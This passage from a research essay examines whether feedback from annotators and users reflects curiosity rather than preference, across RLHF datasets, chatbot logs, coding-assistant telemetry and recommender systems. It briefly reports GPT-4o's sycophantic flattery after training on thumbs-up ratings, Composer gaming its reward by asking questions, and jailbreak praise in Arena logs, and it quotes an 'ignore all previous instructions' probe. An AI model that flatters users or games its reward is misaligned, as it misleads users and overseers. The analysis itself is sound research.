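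PRISM, the dataset behind the South Africa example, gives the opening choice more weight. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe how 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 models. A conversation went like this:

1. The participant wrote an opening message, and up to four different models answered it.
2. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100.
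3. The model with the highest score answered all later messages, with ties broken at random. On each later turn, the participant rated two answers from that same model.

Participants had to continue for at least one more turn, and conversations averaged 3.4 turns. The researchers also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so participants could learn little from a first answer about how a model would handle the rest of the conversation. A participant who knew how the system worked, or figured it out over the six conversations they were asked to hold, could give an intriguing model a high score to see more of it.

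In PRISM, though, this kind of curiosity has little information value. Once a model has won, the participant can't go back to the others, so what they learn about it can't help them choose between models in that conversation. It helps in a later one only if they recognize the same model. A participant might still inflate a score out of intrinsic curiosity, or because they expect the rest of the conversation to go well. After each conversation, participants used sliders to rate possible reasons for their choice, but these were qualities of the answer, such as how factual or well written it was, and none covered choosing a model to see what it would do next.

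### What annotators expect to happen next

An annotator may choose answer A because they expect the conversation to go well after it, even if they don't want to learn anything. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies a general form of this problem. A partial trajectory is a stretch of behavior that stops before the end, such as the first moves of a chess game. People choosing between two such stretches will probably consider how each would continue. Someone who cares only about winning may prefer the game in which White captures the queen, but a system that assumes the choice reflects only the moves shown could learn that capturing queens is a goal in itself.

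In the main example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly and loses 1 point for each step. Trajectory A takes one step to the left, and trajectory B takes two steps. Suppose, for illustration, that A leaves the robot six steps from the treasure and B leaves it three steps away. Counting only the steps shown, A scores higher, at −1 to B's −2. Counting the remaining steps as well, B scores higher, at −5 to A's −7. But a person who believes that the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge may think A leaves the robot only one step away, and so choose A, expecting a total of −2.

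Earlier models of choice handle this badly. One assumes that people count only the steps shown. Another assumes that people know how the world works, so if the edges don't really connect, a system using it will conclude that the person attaches a large reward to the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a trajectory as

sum of rewards in the part shown + V(final state)

where V is how much further reward the person expects from there. V can be wrong. They prove that if choices follow this rule, and the person's expectations are consistent in a certain technical sense, then fitting the rewards and V together recovers the person's goals even when their beliefs are false. In simulations, their algorithm did recover the rewards from choices based on false beliefs.

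Some information value would fit into V, because it is a gain the person expects later. But V in this model depends only on the trajectory's final state, while information value also depends on what the person already knows. The model also describes someone with fixed beliefs judging another agent's behavior, so it can't represent a person whose beliefs change as a result of the choice. If someone enjoys novelty at the moment of choosing, that enjoyment would count as a reward.

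The method is also harder to apply to chatbots, because two different answers leave the conversation in different states. When two routes end in the same place, V is the same for both, so a choice between them depends only on the rewards. A choice between two chatbot answers depends on the sum of each answer's own worth and what the annotator expects from the rest of the conversation. A single comparison isn't enough to separate these two, just as it isn't enough to separate liking from an information bonus.

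Annotators' preferences can also depend on their beliefs about the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. An annotator who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car is clumsy, training it on that preference could send it off the cliff.

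Their model keeps the logistic form of Bradley-Terry, but scores each action by how good it would be if the agent then behaved as the annotator expects. In a simplified setting with noiseless choices, they prove that if false expectations make the annotator misjudge action values by at most δ, the trained agent's expected total reward falls by at most δ / (1 − γ). Here γ is the weight the agent gives to reward at each step relative to the step before. When γ is 0.9, the loss is at most ten times δ.

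They also trained simulated agents to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. Some agents took a random step part of the time, and the simulated annotator could be right or wrong about how often. An agent that never moved at random earned 7.92 on average when the annotator knew this, and 3.49 when the annotator expected random steps 10 percent of the time. Correct beliefs usually gave the best result, but agents that did move at random 10 percent of the time earned 3.11 when the annotator assumed they never did and only 1.47 when the annotator was right.

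The researchers then tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices. They recruited 259 people to compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Before starting, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. After removing people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, they had 46 people in each. They analyzed only the answers in which people said they were extremely confident.

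People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. The control group did not differ detectably from either of the others. People who saw the crash also wrote more negative comments about the car's abilities, which supports the researchers' explanation. But the crash video might also have made people more cautious about driving in general, and their choices don't separate that effect from lower confidence in this car.

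Exploration is hard to detect partly because confidence can look like curiosity. One annotator chooses a bold answer because they are sure the chatbot can follow it through, and another chooses it to find out whether the chatbot can. If the chatbot then fails, both may stop choosing bold answers. An analyst who saw the change could easily mistake the first annotator's loss of confidence for satisfied curiosity.

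### Annotators who are guessing

People also choose unfamiliar answers because they don't know which is better. If half of the annotators in the earlier example guess and the rest choose by preference alone, 43.9 percent choose A, almost exactly the share that doubling the noise produced. Guessing can hide a preference, but it can't reverse one unless the guesses are biased, for example toward the answer on the left.

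Repeating a comparison shows how much people's choices vary. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare chatbot answers to questions they had recently asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. Agreement was 74 percent when they had first called an answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. Ignoring ties, people who picked their favorite in each pair 80 percent of the time would repeat their choice 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is small, but it suggests that choices are unstable even when people care about the question.

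Annotators often can't remember what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. People failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps, and some praised the rejected answer for details that only it contained. Asking annotators afterwards whether they were curious may therefore not produce reliable answers. The result doesn't show that their original choices were guesses, because people can forget a text that they had a good reason to prefer.

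Wu also trained reward models on data in which a known fraction of the choices had been reversed. Reversing 10 percent at random lowered the accuracy of a small model by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was much more sensitive. For a small model, the gap halved when 16 percent of the choices were wrong, and for a larger model, it halved when 33 percent were wrong.

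The effect depended heavily on which choices were wrong. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the clearest preferences left most of the signal intact, but reversing the 30 percent with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed it. Exploration would do most of its damage among close pairs, because an exploration bonus changes the favored answer only when it is larger than the preference gap. But Wu's reversals were artificial, and nobody knows how many of an annotator's close choices are decided by curiosity.

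### What inconsistency can reveal

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether RLHF data contain preferences at all, and propose sorting annotators' responses into four types. They tried this on PRISM and found 44 cases in which the same person had rated exactly the same answer from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Cases | Example of one person's ratings |
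|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real view | 25 | A reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or carelessness | 4 | A reply that only repeated the question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | 1 | A reply agreeing that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person: 63 and 85 |

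These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that 57 percent of all PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. The sorting also depended on the researchers' judgment about questions such as whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about a greeting.

Curiosity is another possible reason for inconsistent ratings of greetings in PRISM. If several models reply to "Hello" in nearly the same way, a participant has no reason to prefer one reply, but the ratings still decide which model they talk to next. Someone might give one greeting 100 just to try that model. There is no way to tell from the ratings whether anyone did this, and carelessness may well be the better explanation.

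Ghafouri and colleagues suggest four tests of consistency:

- **Temporal:** Does the person give the same response to the same item later?
- **Framing:** Does the response survive a change of wording that keeps the meaning?
- **Order:** Does it stay the same when the two answers swap places?
- **Cross-item:** Does the person take a coherent position across items about the same value?

PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. In the framing test on this dataset, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

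To see whether inconsistency affects group judgments, the researchers compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. They report that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict for 18.6 percent of requests on whether the request was harmful. In an appendix, they compare simulated panels of five people drawn from all annotators with panels drawn from only half of them. The verdict changed for 17 requests when the panels came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half.

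They also say that filtering shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. Their detailed results show that this is the gap between the more consistent half of annotators, who rated requests as more harmful, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The measure may also class careful people as inconsistent. Requests within a theme can differ in how harmful they are, yet someone who rates every privacy request about 90 will look more consistent than someone who rates mild requests differently from serious ones. The link between consistency and strictness might therefore partly reflect how finely people distinguish between requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would produce better reward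 models.

These results measure inconsistency, not curiosity. Rating the harmfulness of a request gives no one a chance to try something out, so PluriHarms isn't evidence about exploration. Where exploration is possible, someone who always explores could pass all four tests, just as they would choose consistently in the repeated slot-machine games. Filtering out inconsistent people would then keep the explorer and remove some of the guessers, which could increase the share of choices that contain a bonus. An explorer may also fail the temporal test for a good reason, if the first choice taught them what they wanted to know.

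### The lack of direct measurements

No published study appears to directly measure how often RLHF annotators choose an answer in order to learn something, so the bonus of 0.8 in the example is only an illustration. The real figure could be close to zero in one-off comparisons, and nobody has estimated it for conversations that continue with the chosen answer.

The closest work comes from robotics. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) asked 25 people to design signals for a small household robot called Kuri, such as what it should do while searching for a lost item. Participants could browse thousands of videos, sounds and head movements, and try any of them on the robot. The researchers recorded what people tried separately from what they preferred. They treated a trial as a sign that the person found a behavior interesting enough to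 examine, and used the behaviors people tried and ignored to learn which features matter to them.

The researchers then had 42 other people rank robot behaviors, and used a Bradley-Terry model to infer preferences from those rankings. Features learned from the first group's trials worked better for this than features a computer had extracted from the behaviors alone. Exploratory actions can therefore contain useful information about what people care about, even if they don't show what people like best. But the people in this study had a separate way to explore, so they had less reason to explore through their rankings than an annotator in a continuing chat, who has to use the same button to explore and to state a preference.

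## What do the logs of AI assistants record when users are experimenting?

The people who designed signals for the robot Kuri could try out a behavior without saying they preferred it. Users of AI assistants rarely have separate ways to try something out and to say they prefer it, so most of what they do could be either an experiment or a judgment.

| What the user does | If they are judging | If they are exploring |
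|---|---|---|
| Gives a thumbs up or down | The answer was good or bad | They want to see whether rating changes anything |
| Chooses between two answers | The chosen answer is better | They want to see where it leads |
| Asks for another answer | The first one was bad | The first one was fine, and they wonder what else there is |
| Rephrases the request | The answer missed the point | They want to see how wording changes the answer |
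| Continues the conversation | It is worth continuing | They are finding out what the assistant can do |
| Accepts or edits suggested code | The code is right, or nearly right | They want to run it and see what happens |
| Switches to another model | The other model is better | They want to know what it is like |

### Retries and follow-up messages

Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem about autumn, and then for another, may dislike the first poem. Or they may like it and wonder what else the chatbot would write. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for adapting a chatbot to individual users, assumes that people who send feedback are usually trying to get a more satisfying answer:

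average of (satisfaction with the next answer − satisfaction with the last one) > 0

It allows for exceptions, since a follow-up may simply continue the task or reflect a change in the user's goals. Curiosity is another exception. Someone who has read the first poem has nothing more to learn from it, so they may ask for a second even if they expect the new one to be no better.

Retries made out of curiosity would make some tasks look harder for the chatbot than they are. Suppose 10 percent of users dislike the answer they get, whether they asked for a fact or a poem, and all of them retry. Suppose 20 percent of satisfied poem readers also ask for another poem because they are curious. The retry rate is then 10 percent for facts and 28 percent for poems (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20). Anyone who treats a retry as a complaint will conclude that poems fail almost three times as often as factual answers.

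Researchers who label follow-up messages usually treat them as complaints. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The conversations came from two public datasets: WildChat, where people used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their logs, and LMSYS, from a website where people compare chatbots. The paper's categories, taken from earlier work, count rephrasing a request or asking for clarification as negative feedback. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026) counts requests for repetition or clarification as negative only if they suggest that the previous answer failed.

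*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier attempt to turn such messages into training data. It used GPT-4 to search 148,715 WildChat conversations for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, one of which was a request for revision, and found at least one sign in about 13 percent of the conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages they labeled from the same source. Their tiny sample may partly explain the gap, as may automatic labeling, since GPT-4o-mini found only 36 percent of the feedback they had labeled by hand. But the gap also suggests that the two teams defined feedback very differently.

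Shi and colleagues built 20,281 training pairs from these conversations. In one version, the rejected answer was the one just before a dissatisfied message, and GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer from a summary of what the user seemed to want. Models trained on the pairs did better on standard benchmarks and on the researchers' own test. But because the answer the user saw is always marked as rejected, a pair wrongly records a dislike if the user asked for a revision out of curiosity.

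Liu, Zhang and Choi got mixed results from training on feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn negative feedback, either with or without seeing what the user had said, and trained two small models on the results. When they trained Vicuna-7B on rewrites from WildChat conversations, it scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, if the rewrites used the feedback and 6.38 if they ignored it. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it scored 23.4 with the feedback and 28.0 without it, compared with 26.0 before the training. Using the feedback lowered WildBench scores in all four comparisons. The researchers suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

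*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that user feedback is useful but that automated judges fail to recognize the improvement it brings. In 1,000 examples from real conversations, a large model fixed the user's complaint 89 percent of the time when it saw the feedback and 70 percent when it didn't. For a smaller model, the figures were 53 and 26 percent. When only the response written with feedback had fixed the problem, a judge model preferred that response 34 percent of the time for the large model and 54 percent for the small one. Another model determined whether each complaint had been fixed, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's.

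A user's follow-up message can improve the next answer without showing that the last one was bad. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model pick out the feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Only 47.9 percent qualified, and they excluded the rest from their tests. This filter would remove personal requirements like the vegan recipe, but it isn't designed to detect curiosity.

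Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the labels and train directly on what users say next. For each word or part of a word in an answer, they compare how likely the model was to write it before and after seeing the user's next message:

training signal = ln(probability after seeing the message / probability before)

If the probability of "Hey" falls from 20 to 5 percent, the signal is ln(0.05 / 0.20), or about −1.4, and training makes "Hey" less likely in similar emails. The training data consisted of about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with another model's, and from 83.9 to 85.0 percent on a test of following instructions. Training on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead produced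 smaller gains and slightly lowered performance on hard math and coding questions.

The method largely ignores changes of subject. When someone received a draft email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the training signal was close to zero. But when someone asked for an email to be rewritten in a formal tone, the signal strongly penalized informal words. A user who liked the draft and was only curious about a formal version would have sent the same request.

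Another approach is to learn only from clear verdicts. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) has a model decide whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict before scoring it. Silence, hedging, settling for an answer and moving on all count as unclear. This should remove some exploratory messages, though a curious user can still write something that looks like a clear complaint.

### Test questions and public votes

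Some people come to a chatbot to test it. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) describes users of Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo who asked it "What is 1+1?" out of general curiosity, and more technical users who enjoyed defeating it. *RealityTest* (2026) catalogs messages such as "Ignore all previous instructions, give me a recipe for pancakes," which people send to find out whether they are talking to an AI, and probably not because they want the recipe.

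The LMSYS data comes from Chatbot Arena, whose main purpose is testing. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and say which is better. Liu, Zhang and Choi compared the questions that led to praise with randomly chosen ones. The questions that led to praise were the best written in WildChat, where people mostly had everyday tasks, but the worst written in LMSYS. Many of those in LMSYS were attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to break its safety rules, and users praised it to encourage more harmful answers. Some users may have wanted those answers, while others may just have been pleased that the trick worked. A developer who trained on the praise would reward breaking the rules in both cases.

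In public votes between AI answers, curiosity probably affects the questions people ask more than the answers they choose. Like paid annotators, visitors can read both answers before voting, so they have less reason to explore. They also seldom stay long. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of such votes, found that only 8.8 percent of one group asked a second question, although many of their prompts were short and assigned to them. These visitors had little use for what they might learn, and so almost no reason to vote for a worse answer. If a site reveals the models' names only after a vote, curious visitors may vote carelessly just to see them, but that would mostly add noise.

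### Ratings and reactions

Users learn very little from rating an answer, so a thumbs up is probably a poor way to explore. Ratings are still useful for understanding this problem because developers have trained models on them at large scale and published the results.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers from Meta's chatbot would get a heart reaction. Users gave a heart to about one answer in a thousand. The researchers then trained chatbots on the model's scores along with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on the heart score increased hearts by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight increased them by 28 percent.

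The second version also said goodbye too often. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and in some conversations it said goodbye repeatedly. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to leave hearts when they finish a conversation. The reward model had learned when people react as well as what they like. It could learn a curiosity bonus in the same way if people react more to things that are new to them.

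Before training, Han and colleagues checked whether users who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of answers on the first day had 8 percent higher odds of using it in the second week, after adjusting for factors such as first-day use. For thumbs up, the odds were 5 percent higher. This makes it less likely that hearts reflect only a passing interest, but already enthusiastic users may have both left more hearts and come back more often.

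In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it appeared to like it, so OpenAI released the update. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

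This case concerns approval rather than curiosity, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that people rated flattering answers highly to learn something. It shows that user ratings can affect a widely used model, and that a test in which users seem happy can miss a serious problem. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change could also help separate curiosity from preference, because curiosity is likely to fade as people get to know a model.

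### Continuing or leaving

Developers can also reward answers that keep people talking. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) compared several such signals. Choosing answers that were likely to lead to a long conversation beat the baseline by 12 points in human judgments. But choosing answers that were likely to get any reply at all produced the most controversial messages, possibly because they provoked users into responding. People may answer a strange or provocative message to see what comes next, even if they don't like it.

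Leaving a conversation is just as ambiguous. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) points out that users may leave without comment because they got what they wanted.

Users who continue may also move on to harder requests as they learn what a model can do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how this can make a better model look worse. In a hypothetical test, 100 people use an old model and 100 use a new one to write a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90 percent of the time, but the new model's drafts are excellent far more often. People who get an excellent draft try a difficult email next, such as one raising a concern about their team's direction. On difficult emails, the old model succeeds 30 percent of the time and the new one 70 percent. Yet the old model succeeds on 83 percent of second requests and the new one on only 72 percent,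 because most of the new model's users have moved on to difficult emails.

### Accepted code

Coding assistants have unusually detailed logs. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) describes how GitHub Copilot records each suggestion it shows, whether the programmer accepts it, rejects it or browses alternatives, and when. *Grounded Copilot* (2022) found that programmers use these tools either for "acceleration", when they know what they want and use the tool to write it faster, or for "exploration", when they look through many suggestions for ideas. When they modified a suggestion, they often kept its control flow, meaning the order in which its steps run, and little else. An acceptance may therefore mean only that the programmer found part of the code worth borrowing.

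The company Cursor trains its Tab model directly on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) illustrates the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. These values teach the model to show a suggestion only if it has at least a 25 percent chance of acceptance. With a more complicated version of this reward, Cursor trained a model that made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate.

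Trials can push a suggestion over that threshold. Suppose 30 percent of programmers accept a suggestion, but a third of them only want to run it and then delete it. If every acceptance counts, the average reward is

0.75 × 0.30 − 0.25 × 0.70 = +0.05

and the model learns to show the suggestion. If the trials count as rejections, the average is

0.75 × 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.80 = −0.05

and the model learns not to.

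Logs can also record interest as rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source experiment that logs a rejection whenever the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If someone spends 11 seconds studying an interesting suggestion, the experiment logs a rejection.

Cursor also tracks what happens after its coding agent, Composer, makes an edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training on users' responses and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a live test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Checking whether edits stay in the code should help separate trials from lasting use, but it leaves gaps. At one point Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking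 clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written.

### Trying a new model

People have an obvious reason to explore when a model is new. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users, separating what people asked for from how they worded it. People kept bringing new kinds of tasks, but the average user settled on two to four ways of wording them within about five conversations.

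The researchers then looked at 246 people who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when it became available. These users' last few GPT-3.5 conversations had very similar wording, but their first GPT-4 conversations differed from those about as much as a new user's early conversations differ from one another. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to exploration. The evidence is suggestive, but conversations further apart in time might differ more even without a change of model, and the study didn't compare these people with similar users who stayed on GPT-3.5.

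Many people who try a new model don't stay. *State of AI* (2026) examined usage on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. It describes users "trying on" each new model, and most groups of new users shrank quickly. A few groups that had started with DeepSeek models grew again after two or three months. Early popularity is therefore weak evidence of how many people will prefer a model once they know it. Some of those who left may have liked the model but had only one task for it.

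Companies that test new products often throw away the first days or weeks of data to remove such novelty effects. Li warns that this can cause other problems with chatbots, because users of the old and new models ask similar things at the start of a test, but their requests become less similar as they learn what each model can do. Dropping the early data leaves only the period when the two models are hardest to compare on the same tasks. It also doesn't help if people learned from the old model not to ask for something the new one does well, and never try it again.

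### What a log would need to record

Reading users' messages more closely can reveal some curiosity. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) looked for questions about causes, alternatives or possibilities, and used a model to judge whether users expressed curiosity. But according to the paper, public logs can't directly show users' curiosity or motivation. Someone who silently accepts a suggestion to see what it does leaves no text to analyze.

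Other kinds of information would help more:

| Field | What it could show | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier use of the model or feature | Whether this is a first try or a familiar choice | People also learn from other products and from friends |
| The options on offer | What the user passed over, and whether the choice was a default | The user may not have noticed the alternatives |
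| How long the choice lasts | Whether the user can apply what they learn, for example because the chosen model answers the rest of the conversation | The user may not know, or may have other plans |
| What happened next | Whether the user copied, ran, edited or deleted the result | Bad code can survive because nobody checked it |
| Later return | Whether they chose the option again once they knew it | They may return out of habit |

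A developer would want to know, for example, which of the two poems the user eventually copied, to help tell whether the retry came from curiosity or dissatisfaction. If the user copied the first poem, the retry was probably not a complaint.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures whether OpenRouter accounts return to a model after first using it. It groups accounts by the week they first used the model, then calculates the share that used it again in a given week or later, up to the twelfth week, so an account that skips a week but returns later doesn't count as having left.

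People who return to a model know more about it, so their choice is better evidence of an informed preference than their first try. But *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, found that a model becomes more valuable to people as they get used to it and build their own ways of working with it. They might have become just as attached to another model if they had started with it.

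Returning users may also be unusually curious. Zhu and colleagues found that people who varied their wording more in their first few conversations kept using the service longer. A developer who trained only on returning users' choices would therefore give extra weight to the people who had experimented most at the start.

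## What do clicks and purchases reveal while users are still exploring?

Users of online shops, video sites and delivery apps are often still learning what they like while the system is learning about them. Designers of recommender systems tend to overlook this. The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) warns that people don't necessarily dislike items they have never clicked on. Their clicks are also hard to interpret.

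*IncVNM* (2026) describes a recommender that treats the order in which someone clicks on products in a list as their order of preference. If a shopper opens the page for one tent and then another, the system records that they like the first at least as much as the second. But shoppers also click to find out about a product. Someone who already owns one of the tents and would happily buy it again doesn't need to open its page, and may start with the tent they know least about.

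People sometimes open a video or product page out of curiosity and carry on after realizing that it doesn't interest them. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this "tolerance" in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*. In their two surveys, with 6,644 and 3,864 respondents, nearly everyone reported hesitating over recommendations, and tolerance was a recurring source of wasted time. The researchers then changed a large video platform's recommender so that it no longer counted signs of tolerance as ordinary interest, and next-day retention rose by up to 0.67 percent. The gain is small, and people can return out of habit, but it suggests that those clicks had been a poor guide to what interested people.

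### A user who accepts anything that isn't clearly worse

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) examines what a system can learn from someone who is still exploring. In its model, the system recommends one option at a time, such as a genre of music, and the user accepts or rejects it. Each time the user accepts an option, their enjoyment varies around that option's average, which they don't know in advance. The user remembers how much they enjoyed it, but the system observes only whether they accepted. The system's task is to find the option with the highest average enjoyment.

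For each genre, the user keeps a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true average. In the simplest version it is

average enjoyment so far ± √(2α ln(n) / m)

where m is how many times the user has accepted that genre, n is how many recommendations they have accepted altogether, and α is how willing they are to explore. The user rejects a genre only if the whole interval for some other genre lies above it.

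Suppose α is 1 and the user has accepted 100 recommendations. Of these, 64 were jazz, with an average enjoyment of 1, and 16 were folk, with an average of 0. The other 20 were genres they like about as much as folk. The interval for jazz runs from 0.62 to 1.38 and overlaps the interval for folk, which runs from −0.76 to 0.76. The user will therefore accept more folk, although they have enjoyed it much less. If they had accepted folk 36 times with the same average, its interval would end at 0.51, below the jazz interval, and they would reject it.

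The system can therefore learn more from a rejection than from an acceptance. A user may accept folk because it is their favorite genre or because they don't know enough about it yet. They reject it only once another genre seems clearly better, so if their intervals are right, folk can't be the best option.

Early rejections are less trustworthy because the intervals may be wrong. Suppose the user has tried two genres once each, and the better one is 0.5 more enjoyable on average. If enjoyment follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, there is about a 2 percent chance that the user's first experience of the better genre was bad enough to make them reject it next time. A system that must be right 99 percent of the time can't rely on that rejection.

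The risk falls as the user gains experience, but slowly. The chance that a given interval misses the true average is roughly 2 / nᵅ at most. With K genres, the combined risk is at most about 2K / nᵅ, and keeping it below δ, the permitted chance of error, requires

n = (2K / δ)^(1/α)

For five genres, with α at 1 and δ at 0.01, that is 1,000 accepted recommendations.

Yao and colleagues' algorithm has two phases. In the first, the system helps the user gain experience and rules nothing out. After an opening pass through all the genres, it recommends one genre until the user rejects it, then moves on to the next, and starts again once the user has rejected them all. This produces many acceptances and few rejections. Once the user has accepted about as many recommendations as the formula requires, the system starts eliminating genres. It always recommends the remaining genre the user has accepted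 least often, and permanently drops a genre as soon as the user rejects it. The algorithm returns the last remaining genre as its answer.

The system makes most of the recommendations it needs while waiting for the user to learn. If it could measure how much the user enjoyed each recommendation, the number needed would grow only with ln(1/δ). When it records only acceptances and rejections, and α is 1, the number grows with 1/δ.

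| Permitted chance of error (δ) | System sees enjoyment: ln(1/δ) | System sees only acceptances and rejections: 1/δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,000 |

These figures leave out constants and other factors, such as the number of genres and how close the best two are. A cleverer algorithm would still need the extra acceptances. Yao and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations that have different best options but in which the user may well give exactly the same answers. Until the number of acceptances gets close to 1/δ, the chance of identical answers is too high for the system to keep its probability of error below δ.

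For other values of α, the penalty grows with (1/δ)^(1/α). At a δ of 0.01, this factor is 10 for a very exploratory user with an α of 2, and 10,000 for a cautious one with an α of 0.5. The exploratory user accepts more and so learns faster, which shortens the first phase, but is also slower to reject anything, which lengthens the second. In this model, a willingness to explore can therefore help the system as well as hinder it. Learning is slow because the user lacks experience and the system can't see what they enjoy.

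The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated users who followed the model, with a gap of 0.5 between the best two options. With 20 options, it needed an average of 4,017 recommendations when δ was 0.01 and 7,827 when δ was 0.005, so halving the permitted error nearly doubled the number needed. It found the best option in essentially every run.

They also tried recommending all 20 options equally often and picking the one with the most acceptances. With as many recommendations as the main algorithm used at a δ of 0.01, this was right only 48 percent of the time with 20 options and 13 percent with 100. A standard algorithm that treats acceptances as direct measurements of enjoyment was right 95 percent of the time with 20 options, still short of the required 99 percent.

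Real users sometimes accept or reject things for no reason, so dropping an option after one rejection is risky. In another simulation, users answered at random 10 percent of the time. With 20 options and a permitted error of 5 percent, the system waited for about 12 rejections before dropping an option and was right 97 percent of the time.

However, these simulated users all had fixed tastes and accepted anything that might be good. A real user might reject jazz because they have listened to it all afternoon, not because they have found a better genre. Abir and colleagues found that people who are very uncertain about all their options may also avoid the unfamiliar ones. If a new user turns down unfamiliar genres for this reason, their rejections will be weak evidence of their tastes, and the system could eliminate their favorite genre.

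### When people who lose interest leave the data

Designers also study how interest changes as people see more of the same kind of thing, to decide when to recommend something else. They usually average over all users, but Zhou (2026) argues in *Simpson's Paradox in Behavioral Curves* that the average can be badly wrong about the typical user.

Zhou's main data come from Goodreads, a site where people rate books. The analysis counts how many books someone has rated in a genre, and treats a rating of at least four stars as a sign of interest. It then fits a curve that can rise and fall:

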